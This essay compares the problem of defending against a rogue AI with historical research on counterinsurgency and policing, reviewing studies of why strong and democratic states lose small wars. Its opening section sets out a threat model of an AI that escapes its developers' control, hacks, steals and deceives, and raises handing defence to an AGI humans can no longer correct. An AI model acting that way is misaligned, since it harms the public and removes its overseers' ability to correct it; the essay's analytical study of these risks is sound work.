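# What counterinsurgency and policing show about rule-bound defenders facing adversaries who ignore the rules

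## Why compare AI defence with counterinsurgency and policing?

Counterinsurgency and policing are where states most often use force against people who ignore the rules that bind the state. An army fighting guerrillas has to treat its prisoners humanely. A detective pursuing a gang needs evidence and, for many searches, a judge's warrant. The guerrillas and the gang accept no such limits, and they sometimes win. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect a similar contest between computer systems. A rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers and users, could break into computers, steal money and deceive people. The AI systems defending against it would respect the law, other people's property and the right of humans to approve what they do. These writers fear that the defenders could lose even with more computers, money and people behind them.

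### The argument that good AI would lose

Steven Byrnes (2022) made a pessimistic case of this kind in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can carry out any intellectual project that people can, from start to finish, without human help. Byrnes grants that good, powerful AGIs exist, but argues that the defenders would still fail in many scenarios, roughly for the following reasons:

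1. Attack may be easier than defence. A defender has to protect every power station, laboratory and bank, while an attacker needs one way in. A rogue AI that is indifferent to human life can also start a pandemic, and a defender whose job is to protect people cannot answer in kind.
2. People do not fully trust even the good AGI. Nobody can be sure that a system which behaves well today will behave well with wide powers, so its owners keep those powers narrow.
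3. The defender is short of resources. It has what its owners buy for it. The rogue AI has whatever it can steal.
4. Defence has to start before there is anything to fight. If a rogue AGI could do irreparable harm soon after getting loose, someone must stop people from building it, and those people may have broken no law.
5. The usual remedies (better cybersecurity, global coordination, a more resilient society) probably do not close the gap.
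6. That leaves drastic measures, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or handing the defence to a friendly AGI that humans can no longer correct. Responsible people would be reluctant to take them, and a botched attempt could itself be a disaster.

Only some of these difficulties come from rules. If attack is easier than defence, a defender who follows no rules has the same problem. But mistrust, reluctance to act early and refusal to take drastic measures are limits that defenders put on themselves. We can learn something about such limits from the history of counterinsurgency and policing, but much less about how hard it is to secure a laboratory against a superhuman hacker.

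A defender with more resources than a rogue AI can still lose if it must follow rules that the AI ignores. Researchers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) sometimes start from the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that the defender can copy any plan that works for the rogue AI. A side that begins with 99 per cent of the world's computers and money should then end up with about 99 per cent of the influence over the future. But this requires both sides to have the same options, so it fails when the AI's plan depends on hacking, bribery or blackmail and the defender is not allowed to use them.

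*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025), an essay on whether AI favours attackers or defenders, treats the law as a central constraint on defenders. Courts can hold a defensive AI's owners liable, so an AI that does what they want has to stay within the law in practice. Public backlash tightens this limit, since any breach is more alarming when the AI is more powerful. The essay suggests that, at the extreme, a defensive AI might have to take over the world before it could act even slightly illegally. Parliaments could loosen the rules for defensive AI, but looser rules might endanger citizens. On the other hand, a lawful defender may have money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, all of which a rogue AI would have to steal or fake. The essay leaves it uncertain which side comes out ahead.

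Some lawyers want AI systems to have this handicap, if it is one. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey human laws, arguing that lawless agents could severely endanger life, liberty and the rule of law. They define an AI agent as a system that does computer-based tasks as competently as a human expert. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a report with thirty-two named authors, describes law-following AI as a "plausibly desirable" technology. If Byrnes is right, the proposal has a drawback, because these law-following agents would also have to face any rogue system.

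### Why small wars and policing

Optimists also make this comparison. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in January 2024 that smarter, good AIs would take down badly behaved ones, "the same way we have police or armies." The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which good AIs would not have if anyone could download a powerful model. LeCun replied that American police keep a legal monopoly although many civilians own extremely powerful weapons. When the interviewer asked whether that was going well, LeCun called it a much bigger danger to life than AI. Other optimists argue that decent people have kept violent ones more or less under control for millennia, so good AIs will probably manage to control bad ones too. This historical claim is rather loose, since it leaves out the governments that insurgents have overthrown.

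In a small war, one between a regular army and irregular fighters, the defender usually has more men and weapons but struggles to find opponents who live among people it is not allowed to harm. Police have the same difficulty with gangs. A rogue AI on rented or hijacked servers would be similarly hard to reach, because the machines around it would hold other people's data and run other people's businesses. Wars between states are a poor guide here, because two regular armies usually know where to find each other and the same treaties bind both. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* lists five legal forms that a defensive AI might take: a private security company, a police force, an army, a security service or a sovereign power. The choice matters because each form would bring its own rules. The comparison with counterinsurgency and policing is inexact, partly because guerrillas,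 unlike AIs, cannot copy themselves.

An *insurgency* is an organised armed campaign by a non-state group to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away. The Taliban fought one against the Afghan government and its foreign allies until it took Kabul in August 2021. *Counterinsurgency* means everything that a government and its allies do to defeat an insurgency, whether military, political or police work. In Afghanistan, counterinsurgency by the United States and its partners included bombing Taliban fighters, training Afghan police and paying for roads and schools.

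*Terrorism* is harder to define, and governments have argued over the word for decades. A workable definition is violence against civilians by a non-state group that aims to frighten a wider public for a political end, as in the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004. Terrorism is a method, which a group can use while waging a campaign of insurgency. *Organised crime* is lawbreaking for profit by lasting groups. The Sicilian Mafia, for example, extorts money from shopkeepers but wants only to keep the Italian state out of its affairs, not to replace it, so defeating the Mafia would mean something different from defeating an insurgency.

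*Legitimacy* is the belief among the people an authority governs that it has the right to their obedience. A witness acts on that belief when she testifies against a neighbour because the court seems fair, and not because she fears the police. A *rule-bound defender* is any state, police force or AI system that keeps to legal limits even when its opponent does not. Legitimacy matters to the comparison because it is one of the main things such a defender might gain from its restraint.

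### The rules themselves

For states, the limits come mainly from the laws of war, human rights treaties and domestic criminal procedure. Article 3, which all four Geneva Conventions of 1949 share, covers armed conflicts between a state and rebels. It requires humane treatment for anyone not fighting, including captured rebels, and forbids murder, torture, hostage-taking and sentences without a proper trial. It formally binds the rebels too. The laws of war also forbid attacks aimed at civilians, and attacks on military targets if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military gain. Away from the battlefield, criminal procedure applies. The police need legal grounds for an arrest, a judge must be able to review the detention, and the state must prove guilt in a fair trial.

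These laws contain three different kinds of rule, and arguments about "fighting with one hand tied" tend to run them together.

*Rules on harm* limit how much a defender may hurt bystanders or prisoners. Under such a rule, a commander has to call off an air strike on one minor fighter if it would kill a dozen villagers.

*Rules of proof* require evidence before the defender acts against someone. A criminal court must acquit a defendant if it has a reasonable doubt, even when it is nearly sure of guilt.

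*Rules of permission* require approval from a court, a commander or some other authority. Detectives who want to tap a phone may have to wait for a judge to sign the order, even if their evidence is strong.

A search warrant combines a rule of permission, since a judge must issue it, with a rule of proof, since the judge must first see grounds for suspicion. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes the same mixture in the law governing a defensive AI. The defender could lawfully stop a hostile AI with the owner's approval. Without that approval, perhaps only an official police AI could act, and only if the hostile AI was breaking the law, so no one could lawfully stop an AI that gained control without ever breaking a law.

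Most historical research concerns rules on harm, because armies record where they drop bombs, and journalists and aid workers count the dead. Hardly anyone records the raid that came too late because an approval took two days. This imbalance complicates the comparison with AI, since the best-studied rules may not be the ones that would slow a defensive AI the most. Shutting down a program on a stranger's server need not injure anybody, but it may well require someone's consent and some proof that the program is what the defender thinks it is.

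### What counts as evidence

To measure how much a rule hurts a defender, a researcher first has to define winning. The United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in 2001, but a war that looked like a victory then would be scored as a defeat twenty years later. In Northern Ireland, the Provisional IRA fought to end British rule. It gave up its campaign with the territory still British, yet its political allies went on to share power in the regional government, so the outcome could be coded as a British win or a draw. Scholars who code wars as wins, losses and draws have to make dozens of such judgements, and their results can depend on them.

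Smaller studies avoid the problem by measuring something easier to count, often the number of insurgent attacks in a district in the weeks after an army operation. These counts are harder to interpret, because attacks may fall when the insurgents have been defeated, when they are resting, or when they have moved to a neighbouring district. Police statistics have a similar weakness, since arrests and drug seizures show how much the police did but not whether crime fell.

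The worst trap is the *selection effect*, a false pattern that arises because the cases a researcher observes are not a fair sample. An invented example shows how large it can be. States fight 50 easy wars and 50 hard ones, and they win 80 per cent of the easy wars and 20 per cent of the hard ones, whatever methods they use. They turn brutal mostly when they are in trouble, so they keep to the rules in 40 of the easy wars but only 10 of the hard ones. The restrained states then win 34 of their 50 wars (32 easy and 2 hard), and the brutal states win 16 of theirs (8 easy and 8 hard). Restraint looks more than twice as effective as brutality, even though the example assumes that the choice of methods makes no difference.

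The error can equally make restraint look worse than it is, for example if states were restrained mainly in distant wars that they cared little about and soon abandoned. Weak states also attract insurgencies, while a competent police force may stop a revolt before it begins. Studies that include only wars that took place may therefore miss some of the best results of rule-bound defenders.

Researchers try to correct for this by comparing wars that are similar in such things as terrain, wealth and foreign support. But this doesn't account for differences they can't measure, such as how determined the rebels were or what a general privately knew about the odds of winning.

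A *natural experiment* gets around the difficulty because an accident, rather than the judgement of the people involved, decides who receives a treatment. In December 1969 the United States drew birth dates by lot to set the order in which it would draft young men, many of them for the war in Vietnam. Men whose dates were drawn early were on average similar in health, schooling and attitude to the war to men whose dates were drawn late, so if the two groups later differ in earnings, the draft is the likely cause. Comparing volunteers with men who stayed at home could not show this, because men who volunteer may already differ from those who do not. In a small war, the accident might be whatever leads an army to shell one village and spare a similar one a few miles away.

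Such accidents are rare, and researchers can usually use them to answer only a narrow question. A study of shelled villages can show what happened there over the following months, but not who would have won the war under different rules. Comparisons of whole wars address that larger question, but they are much more vulnerable to selection effects. The two kinds of study can also disagree without either being wrong, because a tactic that reduces violence in a village may still contribute to losing the war.

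## Why do strong states sometimes lose small wars?

Strong states win most of their wars against much weaker opponents, though less often than they used to. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2005) used a list of unequal wars since 1800 to try to explain both facts. Adrien Schu's review of the book for the French Ministry of Defence reproduces the results by half-century as percentages. The numbers of victories shown here are calculated from those percentages.

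| Period | Wars | Won by the weak side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 4 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 16 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 15 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 22 | 51.2% |
| Total | 198 | 57 | 28.8% |

Arreguín-Toft's earlier article, *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), explains how he chose the wars. He measures a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halves the stronger side's figure, because a big state has commitments elsewhere, and includes the war if the ratio is still at least five to one. For the United States and North Vietnam in 1965, the ratio was about fifty to one. Many of the wars that meet this test were not small. In the Six-Day War of 1967, for example, the weak side was Israel, which beat its neighbours with tanks and aircraft. He also counts a stalemate as a loss for the strong side, so the Korean War is listed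 as a success for the weak side. The 29 per cent is therefore the share of unequal wars that the strong side failed to win.

### Unequal stakes

One explanation is that the weaker side cares more. Mack (1975) points out in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* that Algerian and Vietnamese guerrillas could not invade France or the United States. The guerrillas lived under occupation and were fighting for survival, so for them the war was total. The war was limited for the stronger side because defeat would be humiliating but would not threaten life at home.

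A state fighting for survival puts the war before everything else, but a limited war has to compete with schools, low taxes and politicians' other ambitions. If the army wins within months, few people at home object. If it doesn't, casualties and taxes rise, conscripts ask why they should risk death, and opponents of the war gain support until the quarrel at home becomes a burden in itself. Eventually the government cannot send more troops, however many it has. The guerrillas can bring this about without winning battles, as long as they avoid destruction and keep causing casualties and expense. Mack makes this point by quoting Henry Kissinger's 1969 remark that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose."

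Sending more soldiers early on does not solve the problem. Troops who spread out to hold territory are easy to attack in small groups, but concentrating them leaves the rest of the country to the guerrillas. A much larger force could do both, but it would also be harder to sustain politically at home. France had held Indochina for over sixty years with about 15,000 troops. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 and was losing. The decisive defeat, at Dien Bien Phu, involved only 3 per cent of them, but it destroyed the French government's political ability to continue the war.

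Mack applies the same reasoning to moral limits. Britons showed little outrage when Allied bombers set fire to German cities in the Second World War, but napalm and the bombing of civilian areas in Vietnam caused widespread protest. He argues that people question their own side's methods more when their survival is not at stake, and he does not conclude that the British were more callous. If he is right, states will tend to follow rules on harm in the wars they are most willing to abandon, and this selection effect would make restraint look like a cause of defeat.

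Mack's argument does not easily explain the nineteenth century. The peoples whom Britain and France fought in 1880 could not invade Europe, and neither could their grandchildren in 1950, yet the Europeans usually won the earlier wars. Mack replies that these earlier opponents mostly met European armies in open battle and lost before anyone at home grew tired. But that makes the weak side's way of fighting at least as important as its motives. Arreguín-Toft adds that strong states often care a great deal about apparently minor wars. Britain fought the Boers in 1899 because it thought the sea route to India depended on the Cape, and American leaders came to believe that their credibility everywhere depended on South Vietnam. Mack also built the theory mainly on wars that the strong side had lost. Britain beat the rebels in Malaya and Kenya but left Cyprus and Aden, though its survival was not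 at stake in any of them.

### Mismatched strategies

Arreguín-Toft accepts that the public tires of long wars, but he argues that some wars are long because the two sides fight in different ways. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one aims mainly to break the enemy's will. For the weak side, the indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare. For the strong side, which he assumes is the attacker, it is what he calls barbarism, which means systematically violating the laws of war, above all through violence against civilians. Each side can use either strategy, which makes four combinations, and he finds all of them in the American war in Vietnam.

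| | Weak side defends directly | Weak side fights as guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| Strong side attacks directly | Same approach: strong side should win. Example: pitched battles between regular units, 1965–69 | Opposite approaches: weak side should win. Example: American search-and-destroy missions against the Viet Cong |
| Strong side uses barbarism | Opposite approaches: weak side should win. Example: the bombing of North Vietnam, 1965–68 | Same approach: strong side should win. Example: the Phoenix programme to kill Viet Cong leaders |

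In Arreguín-Toft's theory, when two regular armies meet, nothing offsets the stronger side's advantage and the war ends soon. Wars take longer when an army seeks battle with guerrillas, because it can't find them and tends to kill bystanders instead, or when it bombs the civilians of a country with a conventional defence, which usually hardens resistance. Brutality against guerrillas can work because they rely on civilians for food and information and have to leave their families within the enemy's reach. Wars in which the two sides took opposite approaches did last longer, averaging 4.9 years against 2.7 for those in which they took the same approach. But the Russian conquest of the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus, Arreguín-Toft's example of successful barbarism, took from 1830 to 1859.

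Strong sides won 76 per cent of the same-approach wars, and weak sides won 63 per cent of the opposite-approach wars. Arreguín-Toft's article gives no separate win rate for each of the four cells, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in rules. The 76 per cent figure covers both ordinary wars between regular armies and brutal campaigns against guerrillas, so it cannot show that brutality wins.

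The theory also fails to predict most of the weak side's victories. Schu reports the book's final count as 151 same-approach wars and 22 opposite-approach wars, which works out to about 35 weak-side victories in the first group and 14 in the second. So roughly 35 of the 49 victories came in wars that, under the theory, the strong side should have won. The appendix to the 2001 article lists French Indochina, Algeria, the Soviet war in Afghanistan and Vietnam among the same-approach wars that the weak side won, although according to a footnote in the same article, Arreguín-Toft coded Vietnam as a war of opposite approaches. Four kinds of fighting were going on at once in Vietnam, so either label is defensible, and a researcher who already knows who won may lean towards the label that fits the theory.

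Mismatched strategies don't explain much of the rise in weak-side victories either. Between the first half of the nineteenth century and the second half of the twentieth, the share of wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches rose from 5.9 to 22.2 per cent. If the win rate for each type of war had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the weak side's share of victories by about 7 percentage points, but it rose by 39. Schu points out that even in wars where both sides used the same approach, the weak side's share of victories rose from 7 to 32 per cent, so something else must have changed.

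Schu also objects that the scheme has no place for counterinsurgency that tries to win civilians over. The US Marines attempted something like this in Vietnam by placing platoons in villages to work with local recruits. Arreguín-Toft treats the platoons as evidence that an army could fight guerrillas there within the laws of war. But they could succeed only slowly, and on his theory strong states lose when wars drag on.

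### Armies that lost touch with the population

*Rage against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009) excludes wars between regular armies and covers 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. Each had at least 1,000 battle deaths, with 100 or more on each side, and rebels who used guerrilla methods. The study finds the same decline. Great powers defeated 81 per cent of their insurgent opponents before the First World War and 40 per cent after it. For other states, the share fell from 80 to 33 per cent. The spread of guerrilla warfare cannot explain the decline, since the rebels in both periods were all guerrillas. Some of the decline reflects compromise, because the study does not count a deal that gives the rebels a few seats in government as a win for the state.

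Lyall and Wilson blame these defeats on a change in how armies supplied themselves. Until the First World War, soldiers got most of their food and fodder from the people around them, by purchase, requisition or plunder. They were often brutal, but they learned the local languages, who held power and who was feuding. Later armies brought fuel, spare parts and rations from home, lived on large bases and crossed the country in vehicles. They met fewer civilians, so they were worse at telling guerrillas from bystanders, and when they punished the wrong people they drove others to join the rebels.

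To test this, they divided the number of soldiers in each army in the year before the war by its number of tanks and other armoured vehicles, then sorted the armies into four groups. The least mechanised had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, and the most mechanised had between 11 and 108. Moving from the least to the most mechanised group cut a government's expected chance of victory by about half in wars between 1918 and 2005, after allowing for foreign support, national power, terrain and several other factors. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this reduction runs from 7 to 89 per cent, so the true effect could be slight or very large. The result held when they compared wars within the same decade, which makes it harder to attribute to some other change over the century.

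Another of their measures is less convincing. After 1945, governments that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while the rest won 41 of 103. This could be another selection effect, since governments may send helicopters mainly to wars that are going badly.

Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had a tank or other armoured vehicle for every 10 soldiers and patrolled mostly from inside them. The 101st Airborne had 68 soldiers per vehicle and patrolled mostly on foot. Iraqis gave the 101st no tips in May 2003 and about 370 a week by January 2004. The 101st arrested 11 people a day, and the 4th arrested 33, many of them innocent. Short of information, the 4th also took suspects' relatives hostage. It faced more attacks than any other American division, while the 101st faced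 about five a day. However, patrolling on foot was more dangerous, and the 101st lost 84 soldiers, while the 4th lost 34.

This comparison is only suggestive. The 4th had to control Saddam Hussein's birthplace, Tikrit, where it could expect trouble whatever it did. Much of the evidence came from the 101st's own records, and one of the two authors had served in Iraq as a division's chief of plans.

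If Lyall and Wilson are right, looser rules on harm would not have helped twentieth-century armies much, because those armies did not know whom to use the extra freedom against. The study includes one rough test of whether outside pressure to obey the rules made governments less likely to win. Countries that traded more had more to lose from a bad reputation, but it found no clear sign that they won less often. Trade is a poor measure of respect for the law, though, and none of these studies directly measures how closely armies followed it.

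### Colonies and foreign occupiers

Strong sides began to lose most often in the decades when Europe's empires collapsed, and a rough sorting of the wars in Arreguín-Toft's 2001 appendix suggests that the two trends are connected. European powers failed in only 2 of the 16 colonial wars that began between 1900 and 1949, but in 8 of the 9 that began later. In the other wars, the weak side's success rate did not rise, with 13 successes in 26 wars in the first half of the century and 15 in 35 in the second. A few cases are debatable (Ireland could count as a colony, for example), but reclassifying one or two of them does not change this pattern.

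Colonial powers also faced pressure unrelated to the fighting. The Dutch gave up Indonesia after the United States threatened to cut off the aid that was rebuilding the Netherlands. In cases like this, a theory about military strategy or tanks may attribute to military causes an outcome that politicians decided for other reasons.

Lyall and Wilson checked for the effect of decolonisation by marking wars that broke out in the first two years of a new state's independence, and their results did not change. But this check identifies weak new governments, not old empires that were losing interest. The success rate also fell sharply among states outside the great powers, many of which had no colonies to give up. This is a better reason to think that decolonisation is only part of the explanation.

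Lyall and Wilson estimate that after 1918, an occupying power's chance of victory was 59 per cent lower than that of a government fighting on its own soil, other things being equal. They found no such gap before 1918, which fits the idea that mass nationalism made foreign rule harder to impose. The post-1918 estimate is less certain than it looks, because it shrank and lost statistical significance when they allowed for countries with unusually good or bad records.

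### Leaving and being overrun

A foreign army can go home, and foreign powers have usually lost by doing so. The 2001 appendix includes twelve wars since 1945 in which a European power, the United States or the Soviet Union failed against insurgents abroad: Indonesia, Indochina, Tunisia, Morocco, Algeria, Cyprus, Cameroon, Angola, Guinea-Bissau, Mozambique, Vietnam and Afghanistan. In all twelve, the strong side left while its army could still have fought on. France broke the rebel network in Algiers in 1957, and Mack notes that the rebels never regained the military initiative, but Algeria was independent by 1962. Arreguín-Toft judges that American forces had beaten North Vietnam militarily by 1969, four years before they left. Portugal, then a dictatorship, gave up its African wars after its own officers overthrew the government in 1974.

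Governments fighting at home have more to fear from military defeat than foreign powers do, because they can be overthrown. Communist armies drove the Chinese Nationalists off the mainland in 1949, and Fidel Castro's rebels toppled Cuba's government ten years later. Wars of secession can end in military defeat or withdrawal, since a government can give up a province and keep its capital. Ethiopia lost Eritrea in 1991 after the rebels defeated its army, whereas Russia pulled out of Chechnya in 1996 and invaded again three years later. Mack expected white settlers in places like Rhodesia to fight harder than any colonial power because they stood to lose everything. A foreign power's local allies face the same risk once it leaves. The last American combat troops left Vietnam in 1973, and North Vietnamese tanks entered Saigon in 1975.

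Rules that limit harm could contribute to either kind of defeat. An army close to collapse might lose because it held its fire. A government that can simply leave might do so because a rule made the war longer or more expensive than the public at home would accept. Breaking the rule carries a similar risk, because news of atrocities can also turn the public against the war.

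## Do democracies lose to insurgents more often than autocracies?

If public opposition at home makes governments abandon small wars, democracies should have the most trouble, since their citizens can criticise a war openly and vote out the politicians who support it. Gil Merom developed this idea in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003), a book about France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam. He argues that democracies lose because they are unwilling to use enough violence to win. In a review of the book, Arreguín-Toft (2005) quotes Merom's further claim that other states "are not prone to lose small wars."

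Adrien Schu sets out the argument step by step in the French Ministry of Defence's *How democracies lose small wars* (2013). As an insurgency grows, the government sends more soldiers, more of them die, and opposition to the war grows at home. To save its soldiers' lives, the government turns to brutal methods such as heavy bombardment, torture or the removal of whole villages, which Merom considers the cheapest and most effective way to beat guerrillas. Educated people are outraged, and a free press carries their criticism to a mass audience. The government keeps using the same methods but lies about them, and later harasses and arrests its critics. By then the war threatens democracy, and the government concedes defeat to protect it. A more restrained government would also lose, because its casualties would keep rising until the public rejected the war.

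Opponents of a war can constrain a democracy even when they are a minority. Quiggin (2004), in *Merom review*, explains that a state depends on its society for soldiers and money. Conscription is hard to enforce when even a fairly small part of the population strongly opposes a war, and a democracy can't easily silence those opponents for years when the country is in no obvious danger.

Merom compares two colonial wars to show that brutality lets a state win with fewer soldiers, less money and fewer losses. Germany sent about 18,000 soldiers to put down revolts in what is now Namibia between 1904 and 1907, and massacred tens of thousands of people. Britain needed about 450,000 soldiers to defeat the Boers between 1899 and 1902, spent ten times as much and lost 22,000 men. But the Boers had two organised republics with modern rifles and artillery, so defeating them would have taken a large,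 expensive campaign by any method. Britain is also a poor example of restraint, since it caused the deaths of some 25,000 civilians.

Schu objects that brutality often fails. The Soviet Union fought brutally in Afghanistan for nine years and lost, although its public had little chance to protest. The United States moved villagers by force, assassinated Viet Cong leaders and dropped napalm in Vietnam, and also lost. He also doubts the last step of the argument, because only France went far in repressing its own critics, and France regarded Algeria as part of its territory.

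### Comparing the two kinds of government

All three of Merom's main cases are democracies that lost. These cases can't show that democracies lose more often than autocracies, because an autocracy in the same position might also have lost.

An early comparison, Engelhardt's *Democracies, Dictatorships and Counterinsurgency* (1992), covers 25 wars that ten countries had fought since 1945. Democracies won 6 of 16 and autocracies 3 of 9, almost the same rate. But the democracies lost no more than about 2,000 soldiers in any war they won, and they were defeated in all three wars in which they lost more than 20,000. The Soviet Union and China lost more than 2,000 soldiers in each of their three victories. Portugal also tolerated heavy losses in its African wars, with about five times as many deaths relative to population as the United States suffered in Vietnam, but it didn't win. Autocracies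 do seem to tolerate heavier losses, as Merom's theory requires, but this did not give them a better record in these 25 wars.

Larger datasets do show a gap at first sight. Zhukov (2011), in *Counterinsurgency in a Non-Democratic State*, calculated the following figures from Lyall and Wilson's list of insurgencies. Transitional governments are neither firmly democratic nor firmly autocratic.

| Government, wars since 1917 | Wars won | Average length | Median length | Median length of wars won |
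|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 29.7% | 9.3 years | 4.9 years | 2.0 years |
| Transitional governments | 32.8% | 7.8 years | 4.5 years | 4.3 years |
| Autocracies | 42.8% | 8.7 years | 8.0 years | 4.1 years |

Democracies and autocracies fight different kinds of war, though. In data going back to 1808, Zhukov found that 53 per cent of democracies' campaigns were part of a foreign occupation, against 31 per cent for other governments. If occupying a country is as great a disadvantage as Lyall and Wilson estimated, this difference alone would explain roughly half of the gap in outcomes between democracies and autocracies.

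Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, used matching to make the comparison fairer. For each war a democracy fought, a researcher looks for a war an autocracy fought in similar circumstances, based on measurable factors that might affect the result. The researcher then discards the wars that have no close match and compares the outcomes of the rest. For example, a democracy occupying a poor, mountainous country might be paired with an autocracy occupying a similar one, so that the difficulty of occupation no longer counts against democracy. Using insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, Lyall found no relation between democracy and winning or losing.

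He also found no relation between democracy and the length of wars, although impatient voters should make democracies give up sooner. The unmatched figures in the table are ambiguous. The median war lasted 4.9 years for democracies and 8 for autocracies, but the average was slightly longer for democracies because they fought a few very long wars. When democracies won, they won quickly, which could mean that they lose patience after a few years or just that easy wars end sooner.

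Matching can't account for how determined the rebels were. If democracies tended to face more determined rebels, they could be better than autocracies at fighting insurgents and still lose as often.

### Insurgencies that never started

Lyall compares governments that are already at war. Anna Getmansky's *You Can't Win If You Don't Fight* (2013) uses a medical analogy to explain why this could hide a benefit of democracy. Even if hospital flu patients who are given vitamin C die as often as those who aren't, vitamin C might still prevent people from catching flu or from becoming ill enough to go to hospital. Democracy might likewise prevent insurgencies, or keep them from growing into civil wars.

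Getmansky therefore also included peaceful countries. She covered every country with more than a million people from 1950 to 2007 and counted conflicts with as few as 25 deaths in a year. She left out foreign interventions, such as the American war in Vietnam, because governments choose those for different reasons.

She also separated two features of democracy that might have opposite effects. The first is the provision of public goods, such as roads and security, that benefit everyone. A leader who depends on a few generals can pay them off, but one who needs millions of supporters has to provide something more widely useful, so Getmansky measured public goods by the breadth of support a leader needs. The second is the limits that legislatures and courts place on a leader.

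Among otherwise similar countries, those whose leaders needed broad support were about half as likely to see an insurgency begin in a given year. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 30 to 80 per cent of the risk elsewhere. Once an insurgency had begun, leaders' need for broad support had no detectable effect on who won. More democratic governments won significantly less often across all the countries studied, but the difference was not statistically significant among similar countries.

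Getmansky suggests that democracies may be better at counterinsurgency, because rebels avoid fighting a government they expect to beat them. But people with good public services may have less reason to rebel, regardless of who would win. Either way, having fewer insurgencies is a benefit.

Her result on legislatures and courts is more relevant to whether rules weaken a defender. If such limits made governments easy to beat, constrained leaders should either lose more often or make concessions to avoid fighting. She found no clear sign of either. However, she measured how freely a president or prime minister can make policy, which is a poor guide to whether a patrol needs permission to search a house.

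The result may also not apply to the most powerful states. Matching removed the United States entirely from the comparison of which countries had insurgencies, because no autocracy was similar enough in income, urbanisation and education. It also removed most years of the Soviet Union and China, which had no similar democracy to be compared with.

Brookings (2017) likewise reports that countries with strong records on democracy and human rights have far fewer civil wars than hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features. Some of that difference may come from how researchers score regimes. Getmansky notes that political violence affects parts of a widely used democracy index, so a civil war can make a country look like a hybrid.

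### How large a difference could these studies miss?

When researchers find "no relation", they mean that they couldn't distinguish any difference from chance, so there might still be a difference large enough to matter. Lyall and Wilson's dataset contains about 300 campaigns, roughly 90 of them by democracies. If governments win about 40 per cent of the time, a simple comparison of democracies with autocracies has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The true gap would have to be about 17 points for the comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Matching usually widens the margin because it discards campaigns that have no close match.

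The evidence therefore counts heavily against the strongest version of Merom's theory, in which democracies can't win small wars and autocracies seldom lose them. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that democracies are 5 or 10 percentage points less likely to win, and a democratic advantage of that size could go undetected just as easily.

One later study did find a handicap. In *Democracy, Inclusion and Failure in Counterinsurgency*, Asal, Deloughery and Sin (2016) report that countries with both democratic procedures and political inclusion lost significantly more often, though neither factor made a difference alone. They attribute this to a reluctance to be ruthless. The result is a reason to keep the question open, but a finding that appears only when two factors coincide is more likely to be a fluke than one that appears for either factor separately.

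A bigger problem with using any of these studies to judge rules on harm is that many democracies have fought brutally. Engelhardt thinks that democracies generally choose milder methods, but he cites French massacres in Madagascar in 1947 and 1948, and torture and abuse by British forces in Kenya, Palestine and Northern Ireland. Voters can even make a war more brutal. In Vietnam, American commanders used heavy firepower partly because the public at home would not accept heavy American casualties, and Vietnamese civilians suffered as a result.

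Comparing democracies with autocracies is a very weak test of whether brutality works. Suppose, using invented figures, that brutality raises a government's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and that 60 per cent of autocracies and 40 per cent of democracies fight brutally. Autocracies would then win only 4 points more often than democracies, and a study of 300 wars would probably be too small to detect the difference. The same would be true if brutality *lowered* the chance of winning by 20 points.

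Autocracies may also have weaknesses that cancel out whatever they gain from brutality. Byman's *Death Solves All Problems* (2016) reports that, in data from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, autocracies won 16 of 40 insurgencies and lost 12. Most of the rest had mixed results. Autocracies can censor bad news, spy on everyone and deport whole communities, but corrupt officials let weapons reach the rebels, politics produces poor officers, and governments often can't trust their conscripts to fight.

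### The Soviet and Russian record

Russia looks like the best example of successful ruthlessness. Zhukov counted 24 insurgencies against Moscow between 1917 and 2010, of which 21 had ended. Moscow won 18 of those 21, or 86 per cent, and lost only in Afghanistan and in the first Chechen war of 1994 to 1996. He classed the other as a draw. The finished wars lasted four years on average, less than half as long as insurgencies elsewhere.

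This count makes Moscow's record look better than it was, because it includes any revolt that killed at least 100 people on the government side. Lyall and Wilson used a higher threshold and so excluded many smaller uprisings, such as the Kronstadt naval mutiny, which the Red Army crushed within weeks in 1921. In their dataset, Moscow won 6 of 8 finished wars, which is still a good record, but eight wars are too few to prove much.

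Zhukov distinguishes two kinds of Soviet brutality. Weak forces tended to rely on firepower. In the Tambov region in 1921, for instance, the Red Army flattened villages with artillery after ambushes had killed many of its infantry. Where the state was strong, it punished whole communities, mainly by deporting them. In February 1944, after five months of planning, 119,000 secret police personnel took three days to put about 478,000 Chechens and Ingush on trains.

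Violence continued or returned within ten years after 11 of the 79 large deportations between 1920 and 1952. The successful operations moved about 87,000 people on average and the failures about 43,000, so Zhukov concluded that "repression works, but not in moderation." But only 19 of the 79 were responses to a current or recent insurgency, and 5 of those failed, so the wartime comparison depends on very few cases. The government could also carry out mass deportations only where it already had the upper hand, so the largest ones may have succeeded because the rebels were already losing.

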